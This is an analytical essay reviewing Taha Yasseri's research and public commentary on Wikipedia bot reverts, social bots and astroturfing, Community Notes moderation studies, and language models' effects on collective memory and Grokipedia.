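# Taha Yasseri's public commentary on bots, algorithms and the governance of online platforms

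## The Wikipedia bot study and his warnings of 2017

Taha Yasseri is a computational social scientist who studies how people and machines behave together online. He took his PhD in complex systems physics at the University of Göttingen, and his papers of 2009 and 2010 model the patterns that ion beams make on solid surfaces. By 2011 he was publishing on edit wars in Wikipedia. He was later a senior research fellow in computational social science at the University of Oxford, where he worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and then professor of sociology at University College Dublin, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Taha Yasseri*. In August 2024 he became the first Workday Professor of Technology and Society, a chair at both Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin. The software company Workday put €2 million into the post, according to Trinity College Dublin's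 *Taha Yasseri named inaugural Workday Professor for Technology and Society* (2024). He also writes for The Conversation, where academics address general readers, and gives interviews to the press.

A few terms recur in his public commentary. A bot is a program that acts online automatically, for example by editing pages or posting messages. A social bot runs a social media account and may pass for a person. On Wikipedia, a revert is an edit that undoes an earlier one. Emergent behaviour is what a whole system does that nobody can infer directly from the rules its parts follow, such as cars bunching into a jam on a clear road. His later commentary also covers algorithmic curation, the automatic choice and ranking of what each user of a platform sees, and large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok.

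Yasseri's public warnings about bots began with a paper published in February 2017. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reported that bots on Wikipedia had spent years undoing each other's work. The sociologist Milena Tsvetkova led the study, and Yasseri and the philosopher Luciano Floridi were among the co-authors. Bots made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014, though they were usually fewer than one in a thousand of its users. They correct spelling, remove vandalism and maintain links, so they nominally share the goal of improving the encyclopedia.

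### How the team counted reverts

The team used the edit histories of 13 language editions, from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to a cut-off between early 2010 and late 2011, depending on the edition. They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the complete text, for each revision of each article. When two revisions of an article had the same hash, somebody had restored an old version. If version 5 matched version 3, the editor who saved version 5 had reverted the editor who saved version 4.

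To find the bots, the researchers searched for account names containing some spelling of "bot" and added accounts with official bot status. They checked the user pages of the resulting 6,627 accounts and kept 1,549 bots, each with a known human owner. They merged bots with the same owner and discarded reverts between a bot and its owner.

Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, compared with 24 times on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Human editors reverted one another 3 times on average. These widely reported figures are easy to misread because they are totals per account, and a bot makes far more edits than a person does. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits, and that the gap between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once they allowed for how much more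 the Portuguese bots edited.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), gave the English figure as "three times the rate of human reverts", but 105 is 35 times 3, and neither number is a rate. The release also presented the German bots as relatively efficient, without the correction for editing volume.

### Slow and two-sided

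For each pair of editors, the team plotted reverts over time as a line that starts at zero, rises one step when the first editor reverts the second, and falls one step when the second reverts the first. They took three measurements from this line. Latency is the average logarithm of the time between successive reverts. Imbalance is the difference between the two editors' revert counts, divided by their sum. A turning point occurs when the other editor makes the next revert, and reciprocity is the share of possible turning points that occur. If two editors strictly alternate over ten reverts, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 9/9, or 1. If one editor reverts the other ten times and the other never reverts back, imbalance is 1 and reciprocity is 0.

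Human reverts clustered at gaps of two minutes, a day or a year, whereas reverts between bots clustered at about a month. Tsvetkova and colleagues' explanation is that bots work through articles systematically, under a policy that limits how often they can edit, while people watch a short list of pages and can react at once. Bots were also more likely than people to return a revert. *Even Good Bots Fight*, the 2016 preprint by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, reports that 20% of the longer sequences of reverts between bots on English Wikipedia were fast and one-sided, compared with 43% of the human ones. On Japanese Wikipedia the figures were 3% and 51%. The categories come from a clustering algorithm, and one of the team's two checks indicated that the data do not cluster well. The team used the categories to compare groups and did not claim that they were natural kinds.

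The paper also classifies internet bots by what they do and by whether their designers meant to help people or exploit them. The table below gives some of its examples.

| Action | Benevolent | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Web crawlers, researchers' bots | Spam bots that gather e-mail addresses |
| Execute actions | Anti-vandalism bots on Wikipedia | High-frequency trading algorithms, viruses |
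| Generate content | Editing bots on Wikipedia | Bot farms that write positive reviews |
| Emulate humans | Customer service bots | Social bots used for astroturfing on Twitter |

Astroturfing means artificially making a message look popular when few people have spread it. The trading algorithms fit poorly in their column because the typology is supposed to sort by intention, and the team put them there for their effects, which are to make markets more volatile and set off sudden crashes. The typology still clearly separates Wikipedia's bots from propaganda bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues stated that Wikipedia's bots are "gated and monitored", that social bots are not, and that Wikipedia may therefore be unrepresentative.

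Yasseri thought the typology was one of the paper's main merits. In a blog post that week, *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots*, Yasseri (2017) called the work the first look at an ecosystem of bots "at scale using hard data" and singled out the Guardian's report as the press coverage closest to ideal. Naked Security's *Wikipedia's bot-on-bot battles that can last for years* repeats much of that report. Yasseri told the Guardian that quarrels between people tend to die down within days, whereas bots "might continue for years". The newspaper's main example was Xqbot and Darknessbot, which clashed over 3,629 articles between 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits, and Darknessbot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's.

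Those figures add up to a little over 3,700 reverts on 3,629 articles, or roughly one per article, whereas two programs stuck in a loop would produce many reverts on the same page.

### Were the reverts conflicts?

Wikipedians objected quickly. In June 2017, *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), part of a research newsletter in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviewed the paper critically. Aaron Halfaker, a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, wrote the review. Yasseri had by then given interviews to Wired, the BBC and Sputnik, and had told Sputnik, "The main reason for conflicts is lack of central supervision of bots." Halfaker replied that English Wikipedia has a Bot Approvals Group that supervises them and that many other editions have something similar. The team had also not looked at what the reverting edits contained.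 Reverts between people often signal a dispute, but nobody had checked that the same holds for bots.

Halfaker then replicated the study with R. Stuart Geiger, an ethnographer at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017), they rebuilt the data for seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and found 561,936 reverts between bots on article pages. After reading individual cases closely, they used the summaries that bots attach to their edits to sort all the reverts by type, and checked samples by hand.

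Xqbot and Darknessbot turned out to be updating redirects after people renamed articles. A Wikipedia article has one official title, and other pages redirect readers to it. When somebody renames an article, its old title becomes a redirect too, so a reader following an older redirect passes from A to B to C. Bots repair this by pointing A straight to C. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and Darknessbot updated the redirect again. This restored the exact text the redirect page had held before Xqbot's edit, so the fingerprint method counts it as a revert. Both bots were running the same code and doing the same job, and any disagreement was between the two editors over the spaces.

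Repairing redirects and maintaining links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on that page. These results seem to conflict with the original finding that bots return each other's reverts because the two teams measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair on each page. When two bots repair thousands of redirects, each sometimes reverts the other, so their reverts can balance overall even if they never trade reverts on a single page.

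Genuine conflicts did occur. For four days in July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored, up to 41 times on one article and 396 times in all. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot and FrescoBot followed conflicting rules for writing a link, and nobody noticed for more than two years. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of reverts are real conflicts, and no more than 4% by their most cautious count. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict the two examined.

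There are two reasons for some caution about the 0.5%. First, Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and both authors had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the answer, though they published their data and code. Second, the data include 2013, when bots removed huge numbers of old language links that Wikidata, a central database, had made redundant. That year accounted for 99,694 of the 244,793 reverts on English Wikipedia, and all of the 2013 reverts came after the original study's data ended. The share of conflicts in the original decade could therefore have been somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to support the picture of bots at war. Reverts between bots were at most 1% of bots' edits to articles, so even at the 4% ceiling, real conflict accounts for no more than one in 2,500 of those edits.

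Tsvetkova and colleagues had conceded part of this in the original paper. They traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between Wikipedia's language editions, and said that the conflict they had observed probably ended when Wikidata took over the task. But they also blamed the absence of "a formal mechanism for coordination", although they described the official approval every bot needs.

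### His answers in June

*Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview from that month, discussed the implications. David Sutcliffe, who edited the Oxford Internet Institute's blog, mentioned that Wikipedia knew about the reverts and considered them a minor problem, and asked what other systems the team might have studied. Yasseri did not respond to the first point, but in answer to the question he named Twitter bots, which had become important in propaganda, and the crawlers that harvest personal information. Earlier, he had explained that the result surprised him because Wikipedia's bots follow the same rules towards the same goal, whereas trading algorithms compete and are expected to clash.

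Surprise is a fair reason to be interested in the question, but it does little to answer the charge that the problem is small, because something surprising can also be rare.

Sutcliffe asked why anyone should worry about bots behaving badly when people do so all the time. Floridi replied that without rules or "some kind of normative framework" that promotes collaboration, even good mechanisms do not guarantee a good outcome. The replication fits this remark rather well, though not in the way Floridi meant it, because Wikipedia has such a framework. Its bots need approval for each task, operators must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Real conflicts between the bots are rare, and people fix them.

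### "Never mind killer robots"

Yasseri made his broadest claims at the end of August, just after the heads of more than 100 AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. In *Never mind killer robots*, an essay for The Conversation, Yasseri (2017) replied that "the real threat is much bigger" and came from the machines themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The World Economic Forum republished it as *Forget about 'killer robots'*.

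Yasseri argues that long-range prediction fails in complex systems such as an economy or the weather, because the parts do not interact in a simple, proportional way, small changes can have large effects, and nobody can know the exact state of the whole. He applies this to Wikipedia, where the bots are simple and share one goal, but the site has no central management, so pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years "without anyone noticing". Turning to more capable machines, he writes that chatbots built to talk to people can end up arguing when they talk to each other. Driverless cars that learned to drive in Germany might misread the unwritten rules of Italian roads, which could make an ordinary crossing lethal. He adds that he doesn't "even want to think about" a whole system of unpredictable killer robots.

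The rest of Yasseri's argument depends on the Wikipedia step, the only one backed by data, and that step is weaker than he makes it sound. Less than three months after Halfaker's review, he repeated the point about central management without mentioning the approvals groups. Mathbot and FrescoBot do show that two harmless programs can undo each other's edits for years without anyone noticing. But they did so only 41 times, which is little support for his phrase "a massive waste of resources".

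He also says that bots cooperate far better on German than on Portuguese Wikipedia, and that only differences between the human editors can explain it. His own paper gives another explanation, based on editing volume. The mistake matters because his comparison of German and Italian cars rests on the same idea, that one technology behaves differently in different cultures. He had also used that comparison in the February press release, with the autobahn and the Tuscan hills. The paper does report other differences between editions, such as more evenly balanced reverts by bots in the smaller ones, but these fall far short of showing that culture changes how a machine behaves.

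The essay treats more autonomy for Wikipedia's bots as a likely source of further surprises, though he later welcomed AI tools there.

### Does unpredictability grow exponentially?

Yasseri writes in the essay that complexity, "and therefore unpredictability", "increases exponentially" as more individuals join a system. This is close to a mathematical claim, and whether it is true depends on what one counts.

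The number of pairs of bots that could interact grows quickly as bots are added, but the growth is quadratic, not exponential. Among *n* bots there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 bots make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds 10 more. With 1,000 bots there are 499,500 pairs, 11,100 times as many as with 10.

Counting joint states gives a different result. If each bot can be in one of two states, say active or idle, a system of n bots has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten bots have 1,024, eleven have 2,048, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹. This growth is strictly exponential, and it is probably the best justification for his sentence.

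But a large number of possible states does not make a system hard to predict. A thousand lamps on timers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and anyone with the timetable knows which one will be showing at nine o'clock. Even without the timetable, if each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, describing the pattern takes one yes-or-no answer per lamp, so the uncertainty measured this way grows in proportion to the number of lamps, *n*. In the weather systems he mentions, small measurement errors can grow exponentially over time, but the number of parts can stay the same.

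The Wikipedia study supports neither the quadratic nor the exponential version. The team did not vary the number of bots while holding everything else fixed, or measure how well anyone could predict what the bots would do. Their evidence on bot numbers, if anything, points the other way. They inferred from the more balanced exchanges in smaller editions that conflict was more likely where there were fewer bots, which they found counterintuitive. This is not a clean test, since bots are also more active in small editions. Growth in the number of bots levelled off after 2008, but reverts between them kept rising. In Geiger and Halfaker's longer series, reverts peak in 2013 and then fall, on English Wikipedia from 99,694 to 13,245 in 2016. The big change was in the bots' tasks, after Wikidata replaced the old interlanguage links.

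His chatbot example does not help his case either. In the paper, this is a 2011 conversation between two programs at Cornell University that went from a greeting to an argument about God in about a minute and a half. Two is the fewest that can interact. If the example supports anything in the essay, it supports his other claim, that more sophisticated machines are harder to predict. He would have done better to make the weaker claim that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents, so testing each car or bot on its own can miss problems that appear only when they interact. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT are a small example of such a problem, caused by a bug and involving only two bots. In a 2024 article on a sociology of humans and machines, he and Tsvetkova returned to machines that interact with each other and with people.

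## Social media manipulation and moderation on the Wikipedia model

People build bots to improve Wikipedia, but on social media they also build them to deceive. Yasseri discussed this in *Taha Yasseri, Oxford Internet Institute*, an interview that the media technology magazine FEED posted online on 4 November 2019 and ran in issue 21. He said that people have always followed the choices of those around them, and that platforms now show them the choices of millions of strangers. His team had tested this in an Oxford museum, where visitors chose a favourite from nine pictures and half the visitors could see the votes so far. The same picture won in both groups, but by a much bigger margin among the visitors who saw the votes. Bought likes exploit this habit, because a fake count can attract real people.

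### Real and artificial popularity

Yasseri wanted platforms to look at "the network behind these numbers" when counting likes, and to suppress the artificial boosts they find. He told FEED that 1,000 likes from isolated accounts with few followers and little content of their own are much more likely to be "Astroturf" than 1,000 likes from people who follow each other and saw the post as friends passed it on. Ordinary users can't tell the two apart because they see the same total, but platforms have data on who follows whom.

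He recommended that users try Botometer, an Indiana University tool that examines a Twitter account's followers, tweets and retweets and estimates how likely the account is to be a bot. He warned that it makes errors and that people can study such tools to build bots that evade them. He admitted that he had no hard data on how many likes people buy.

The network test could miss the kind of manipulation Yasseri thought most effective. When FEED asked him for the best way to boost a message artificially, he guessed that the same content from four different accounts would persuade people more than one account with many more likes, because a choice carries more weight when friends, colleagues and family have all made it. Bots that worked this way would need a place in several communities, so they would not look isolated. The test would catch cheap bought likes, but it could also flag genuine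 newcomers, who have few followers and have posted little.

### Judging users by their history

In January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter launched Birdwatch (later Community Notes), in which volunteers write notes that add context to other people's posts. Yasseri argued in a blog post that March, *In Social Media content moderation*, that Birdwatch and most other moderation policies assess posts one at a time and so miss how a user changes. He wanted platforms to identify "escalating" users early and warn them, then take more serious steps if they carried on.

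His evidence came from *Islamophobes are not all the same!* (Vidgen, Yasseri and Margetts, 2019), which a journal had published that month. The team collected a year of tweets, starting in April 2017, by followers of the British National Party, a far-right party in the UK. They kept people who followed the party all year and tweeted in English, and removed 114 accounts that averaged more than 40 tweets a day, which left 5,128 users and 5.2 million tweets. Botometer gave the removed accounts an average bot probability of 0.63, against 0.29 for the rest, so some were probably busy humans, but keeping all 114 in gave similar results.

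A machine learning classifier labelled 10.8% of the tweets implicitly Islamophobic and 5.3% explicitly so. The team divided the year into 100 periods of 1.7 to 8.7 days, each with the same number of tweets, and gave each user the strongest label among their tweets in each period. They then fitted a latent Markov model, in which each user is always in one of a few hidden states, to estimate how users behaved in each state and how often they moved between states. The three states were one in which users almost never posted Islamophobia, a mixed one, and one in which they had an 81% chance of posting something explicitly Islamophobic in a given period.

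Clustering users with similar sequences of states produced five groups. The team added two more for the 2,202 users who had never sent an explicitly Islamophobic tweet.

| Group | Share of users | Average tweets in the year | Islamophobic tweets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Very Low | 14.0% | 131 | 3 |
| Low | 27.0% | 281 | 18 |
| High | 9.2% | 2,389 | 252 |
| Very High | 8.8% | 6,045 | 1,283 |
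| Escalating | 4.8% | 1,269 | 129 |
| De-escalating | 7.4% | 1,454 | 243 |

These averages imply that the Very High group, about 450 people, wrote around two-thirds of the Islamophobic tweets. This is the best argument for looking at users, since moderators with limited time could start with 450 accounts instead of some 850,000 tweets. A long record of a user's posts also gives context for borderline ones and reveals people who constantly post things just mild enough to stay up. Vidgen and colleagues suggested using about 12 months of data, and mentioned warnings, quarantines and loss of advertising income as alternatives to a ban.

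The case for early warnings is much weaker. The Escalating group wrote only about 4% of the Islamophobic tweets, and the team could identify its members only after the year was over. At the start, Escalating users posted about 30% of the average amount of Islamophobia, while De-escalating users posted about 240%. A platform that issued warnings based on the first few weeks would therefore have warned the De-escalating users and missed the Escalating ones. Vidgen and colleagues think the terrorist attacks early in the period may have provoked many of the De-escalating users. They did not test whether anyone can predict escalation or whether a warning stops it.

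The proposal also has drawbacks that Yasseri does not discuss in his post. To find the worst users, a platform would have to score everyone's posts for months, including those of the 29% of users in this sample who never posted anything Islamophobic. Vidgen and colleagues say that many users in the two lowest groups may be journalists, academics or supporters of other parties.

Errors would build up too. One of the classifier's main mistakes was to label tweets that discuss Muslims without hatred as implicitly Islamophobic, so people who often write about Islam, including Muslims, would collect more false labels than others. Appeals would be harder than for a single deleted post, because a user contesting a label like "escalating" would need to see every post and score behind it. A platform could reduce these problems by using the record only to decide which accounts a moderator reads first,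 and by penalising people only for posts it can show them.

### The case for collaboration

Yasseri's March post described Birdwatch as a way for users to collaborate on notes, but he later decided that it lacked collaboration. He addressed social media more broadly in a talk called "Why Wikipedia Works; and Social Media Not So Much". The conference page, Thinking Digital's *Taha Yasseri*, presents the problem as a paradox of openness, in which the open web was supposed to improve humanity but may have led people to value truth less.

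Yasseri sets out the full argument with the computer scientist Filippo Menczer in *Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?* (2021). The paper starts from the fact that Wikipedia editors who disagree have to share one article. They might never talk to each other by choice, but they edit each other's text, and research on edit wars found that most end in consensus "after enough time". In simulations, editors reached consensus however polarised they were at the start, and banning those with extreme opinions made consensus harder to reach. Social media users don't have to share anything and can freely unfollow opponents. Platforms also rank posts by engagement, which people win most easily by pleasing their own side.

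The finding about bans fits poorly with Yasseri's March post, whose "more serious interventions" could well include suspensions. Someone who posts hatred differs from an editor with extreme opinions, but a platform that followed both pieces of advice would need to define the difference.

A later version of the paper uses Birdwatch data up to December 2022, comprising 586,462 ratings by 15,023 reviewers. Yasseri and Menczer looked at groups of three reviewers who had all rated each other's notes. If reviewers belong to two camps, either all three agree, or two agree with each other and both disagree with the third. Only 25% of the groups broke this pattern. Since 39% of ratings were negative, disagreements scattered at random would have broken it in about 49% of groups (3 × 0.39 × 0.61² for exactly one disagreement among the three pairs, plus 0.39³ for three). Reviewers therefore do appear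 to divide into two camps. The paper also reports that 60–70% of pairs rated each other the same way, but this is weaker evidence because chance alone would give about 52%.

Yasseri and Menczer concluded that Birdwatch only asked people to validate each other's notes, and that platforms should make reviewers with opposing views reach a consensus. They added that collaborative moderation would hinder astroturfing. This second claim is less certain, because coordinated accounts also manipulate Wikipedia, as Yasseri and Menczer acknowledge, and Wikipedia has had to develop a complex system of rules, administrators and tools to deal with them.

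### How Community Notes works

The system has changed since then. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a study from Yasseri's group, describe how it works:

1. A volunteer joins with an account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record.
2. New members can only rate other people's notes. They gain points when their rating matches a note's final status, and can write notes once they have five points.
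3. A writer picks a post, says whether it is misleading, and explains why, preferably with links. Other users can also request a note.
4. Members rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
5. An algorithm places members on a spectrum of opinion according to their past ratings. X shows the note under the post only if enough members from opposing parts of the spectrum find it helpful.

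In the pilot, X showed whichever note got the most "helpful" ratings, so one camp could win by outnumbering the other. The fifth step, known as a bridging algorithm, is X's answer to the polarisation that Yasseri and Menczer measured. It identifies agreement between the camps without requiring them to talk to each other. Meta and TikTok both announced similar systems in 2025.

### Who writes the notes, and what they cite

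In *Grokipedia*, an essay for The Conversation mainly about Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia, Yasseri (2025) argued that Community Notes volunteers select themselves and so tend to share motives, values and often politics. He also complained that the design limits direct discussion, which he contrasted with "the current simple up or down-voting", a phrase that understates what the bridging algorithm does.

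Activity in Community Notes is uneven. In the first four years, 227,702 people wrote 1.6 million notes, and one account wrote 33,186 of them. Mohammadi and colleagues think this account is probably automated. It flags cryptocurrency scams and always links to the same antivirus site, which made that site the fourth most cited source in the system. Self-selection can be useful, however. Mohammadi and colleagues review a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues, which found that contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no clear loss of quality.

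On bias, Yasseri wrote that the most cited source after X itself is Wikipedia, and that the others are mainly "centrist or left-leaning outlets". In his own group's paper, Mohammadi and colleagues describe the sources as predominantly neutral, with several left-leaning ones. They rated only the 30 most cited sites in English-language notes, using scores from Ad Fontes Media. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), a separate study that used Media Bias/Fact Check, classified about 52% as left-leaning, 34% as neutral and 14% as right-leaning. The two studies used different scales and different sets of links, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the second supports Yasseri's wording better than the first.

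He also wrote that note writers use "the same list of approved sources as Wikipedia". Mohammadi and colleagues describe a looser standard, in which X tells writers to include links and asks them whether most people would trust the source. Either way, the political lean of the sources is weak evidence of the writers' own politics. A conservative correcting a false claim may link to a left-leaning newspaper because it covered the story.

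### Does discussion improve the notes?

Contributors do seem to want to talk to each other. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) describes an invitation-only Discord chat group where early contributors with different politics discussed how to write notes. Others argue in the notes themselves, often by writing "NNN", for "note not needed".

Yasseri's group tested the idea in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 432 American Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on misleading political posts, first alone and then in pairs by chat. Three PhD students from outside the US, who served as experts, gave the individual notes an average of 2.9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the joint notes 3.4, a gain of about 17%. The gain was smaller among ordinary Republican raters,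 and among Democratic raters the difference was not statistically significant. Because everyone wrote alone first, part of the gain may come from writing a second draft.

The result on party labels is more reliable because the team assigned them at random. The experts' scores rose by 0.76 points when partners could not see each other's party. When they could, the scores rose by 0.16 and ordinary raters of both parties saw no improvement. Mixed pairs improved more than Republican pairs on posts from Republican accounts, but the mix made no clear difference on posts from Democratic accounts. Juncosa and colleagues recommend that platforms bring together people with different views and hide their affiliations. This is more cautious than the paper with Menczer, in which collaboration was supposed to produce consensus at any level of polarisation.

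Pairing people up also takes time, so Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tried replacing the partner with a language model in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. In their experiment, 893 Democrats and Republicans had ten minutes to write a note. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or restated it, and the writers had seven minutes to revise. The researchers told about half of the writers that a human expert had written the feedback, which made no significant difference. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes.

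Mohammadi and Yasseri measured how much writers used the feedback by comparing its text with the revised note, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. A 0.1 increase in this score multiplied the odds of a better result by about 1.4 with Democratic raters and 1.3 with Republican ones. Writers were least likely to use counterarguments. When they did, their notes improved more than with supportive feedback, but the advantage was clear only among Republican raters. Among Democratic raters, the two estimates were almost the same, at 3.71 and 3.66 on the model's log-odds scale.

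These results are weaker evidence for counterarguments than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose at random which feedback people received, but the writers decided how much of it to use, and more careful writers may both use feedback and write better notes. Notes that resemble GPT-4's prose also score higher, and raters may simply prefer that prose. The team also did not check whether the notes were accurate. In the October essay, Yasseri wrote that a project of his had shown that deliberation improves "accuracy and trust", even between humans and AI. If he meant this experiment, he overstated its findings, because it measured helpfulness after a single round of feedback.

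### Is it too slow?

Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts once they appear. In the literature Mohammadi and colleagues review, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that posts with notes spread less widely, and Chuai and colleagues (2026) found that notes reduce reposts, especially of posts with images or video. But an earlier study by Chuai's team (2025) found 13.2% more anger in the replies after a note appeared.

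But Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever got a visible one. Some of the other posts didn't need a note, so not all of them were failures. In one striking case, though, X displayed none of the 90 notes proposed for Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot.

When notes do appear, they take 26 hours on average. Zhang and colleagues (2025), also in the review, found a similar delay of about 24 hours, while 99.3% of misleading posts got debunking replies within two hours. Chuai and colleagues (2026) reported that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post reaches its half-life.

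The delay is a serious objection to the Wikipedia model. People may read a Wikipedia article for years after an edit war that lasted months, but a post may reach most of its readers in a day. Mohammadi and Yasseri accept that live collaboration between people could lengthen the delay, and they offer AI feedback as a substitute that needs fewer resources. But the 26-hour delay runs from when someone writes a note to when raters approve it, and 87.7% of notes never leave the "needs more ratings" stage. Better drafting helps only if it makes raters agree sooner, which neither experiment measured.

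Rating is also the easiest part to manipulate. Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that a small share of bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing. Because a note needs agreement across camps, it is hard for an organised group to push one through but easier to block one.

Slow discussion would suit claims that keep coming back, such as false statistics about vaccines, because contributors could agree on the wording once and reuse it. Yasseri and Menczer make a related suggestion that moderators should work on whole conversations instead of single posts.

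## Language models, Wikipedia and Grokipedia

In *The Memory Machine*, Yasseri warned that language models could narrow the collective memory of whole societies, the shared accounts of the past that hold a community together. The essay appeared on 11 February 2025 on Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law. He writes that Wikipedia keeps several such accounts side by side, with articles on the September 11 attacks next to articles on the conspiracy theories about them. He fears that language models will replace these with one standard account.

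Yasseri argues that a language model repeats the accounts that dominate its training data and drops minority ones, because it produces likely sequences of words. Its output then becomes training data for later models, which narrows the range of accounts further. In his view, readers regard the model as an authority and mistake its answer for wide agreement. People who disagree then think they are alone and say nothing, which makes their view even harder to find.

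### Do likely words crowd out minority views?

Yasseri cites research showing that models imitate average human behaviour but do not reproduce its diversity well. His explanation, that models pick probable words, is too simple. Suppose 70% of the texts on an event give one account and 30% give another, and a model chooses between them in a single draw. If it always took the likelier option, it would give the majority account every time. But chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would leave the minority account in 30% of answers. How much the minority account loses depends partly on developers, who can make the likelier account more frequent by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T and then rescaled, so at T = 0.5 the majority account's share is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%.

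Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in the two encyclopedias. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely its author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two probabilities across its sentences.

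Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that leaned further right, and this slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos fitted a line that estimates the rightward shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia as 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's ideology score, where negative scores are liberal. The Grokipedia biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 would be 0.18 further right than the Wikipedia one, and that of a liberal with a score of −0.5 would be about 0.05 further left.

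Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans had much more conservative-sounding text than Wikipedia's, but almost no more liberal-sounding text. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, but they add that their classifier can't separate a sentence that takes sides from one that merely describes a politician's positions. A model that flattened all political views into one would not write this way, though Yasseri's worry may still apply within a single article.

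### Model output as a source

There is good evidence that language models' output is later used as a source, though the known cases are not quite the ones Yasseri had in mind. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found 1,050 citations on Grokipedia to X users' conversations with Grok. One of these citations supports a claim near the top of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and links to a conversation in which the user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Koch and Posztos report that other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

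This loop is faster than the one in the essay because it doesn't require training a new model. It is less clear whether it narrows the range of accounts. In Verhofstadt's article, it instead carried one user's hostile request into an encyclopedia.

### The illusion of consensus

Yasseri uses this phrase in two senses. In the February essay, it means that people hear one source's claim repeated and believe that several independent sources agree. In his Conversation essay that October, it means an authoritative answer that hides uncertainty or disagreement. This second sense doesn't require repetition, so a single chatbot reply can create the illusion.

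Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeats a mistake from Wikipedia's article, "Commissioned on 1996", without a notice crediting Wikipedia. A reader who compared the two would find them in agreement, although one had copied the other. Triedman and Mantzarlis found such a notice on 56% of Grokipedia's articles, but only about one in 100,000 of its citations led to a site run by the Wikimedia Foundation.

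These findings show that the conditions for the illusion exist, but not that readers fall for it. Yasseri's museum experiment showed that people follow the visible choices of others, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show how many people chose it.

The last step, in which people fall silent, is the most speculative. Yasseri takes it from the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence", in which people who sense little support for their opinion hesitate to voice it, so others hear it less and hesitate too. He gives no evidence that language models have this effect. One reason to doubt it is that someone who asks a chatbot a question in private has no audience to fear. For the effect to occur, the model's answer would have to change what that person believes friends and neighbours think.

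### Can a language model look things up?

Yasseri also wrote in February that language models "lack the ability to verify facts or access real-time information". This is true of a model on its own, which gets no new information after training unless somebody supplies it, but it was already untrue of the chatbots many people used. OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. With search, the system sends a query, retrieves pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question. Open Future (2026) describes Wikipedia as both training data for AI systems and a live service they fetch content from.

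Search can reduce some of the dangers the essay describes, since a chatbot can find and link to a minority account that was rare in its training data. But the chatbot can also find Grokipedia, and checking a claim against an encyclopedia written by another language model does not necessarily provide independent support. Yasseri's point about repeated sources therefore still holds after the correction to his statement.

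### "The same at best"

In October 2025, shortly before Grokipedia's launch, Yasseri wrote about it in The Conversation. He agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased. Its volunteers can cite only published sources, so it inherits the biases of the media and universities, and about 80–90% of the English edition's editors identify as male. But anyone can read editors' arguments in the edit histories and talk pages, warnings mark disputed claims, and anyone can try to fix a problem.

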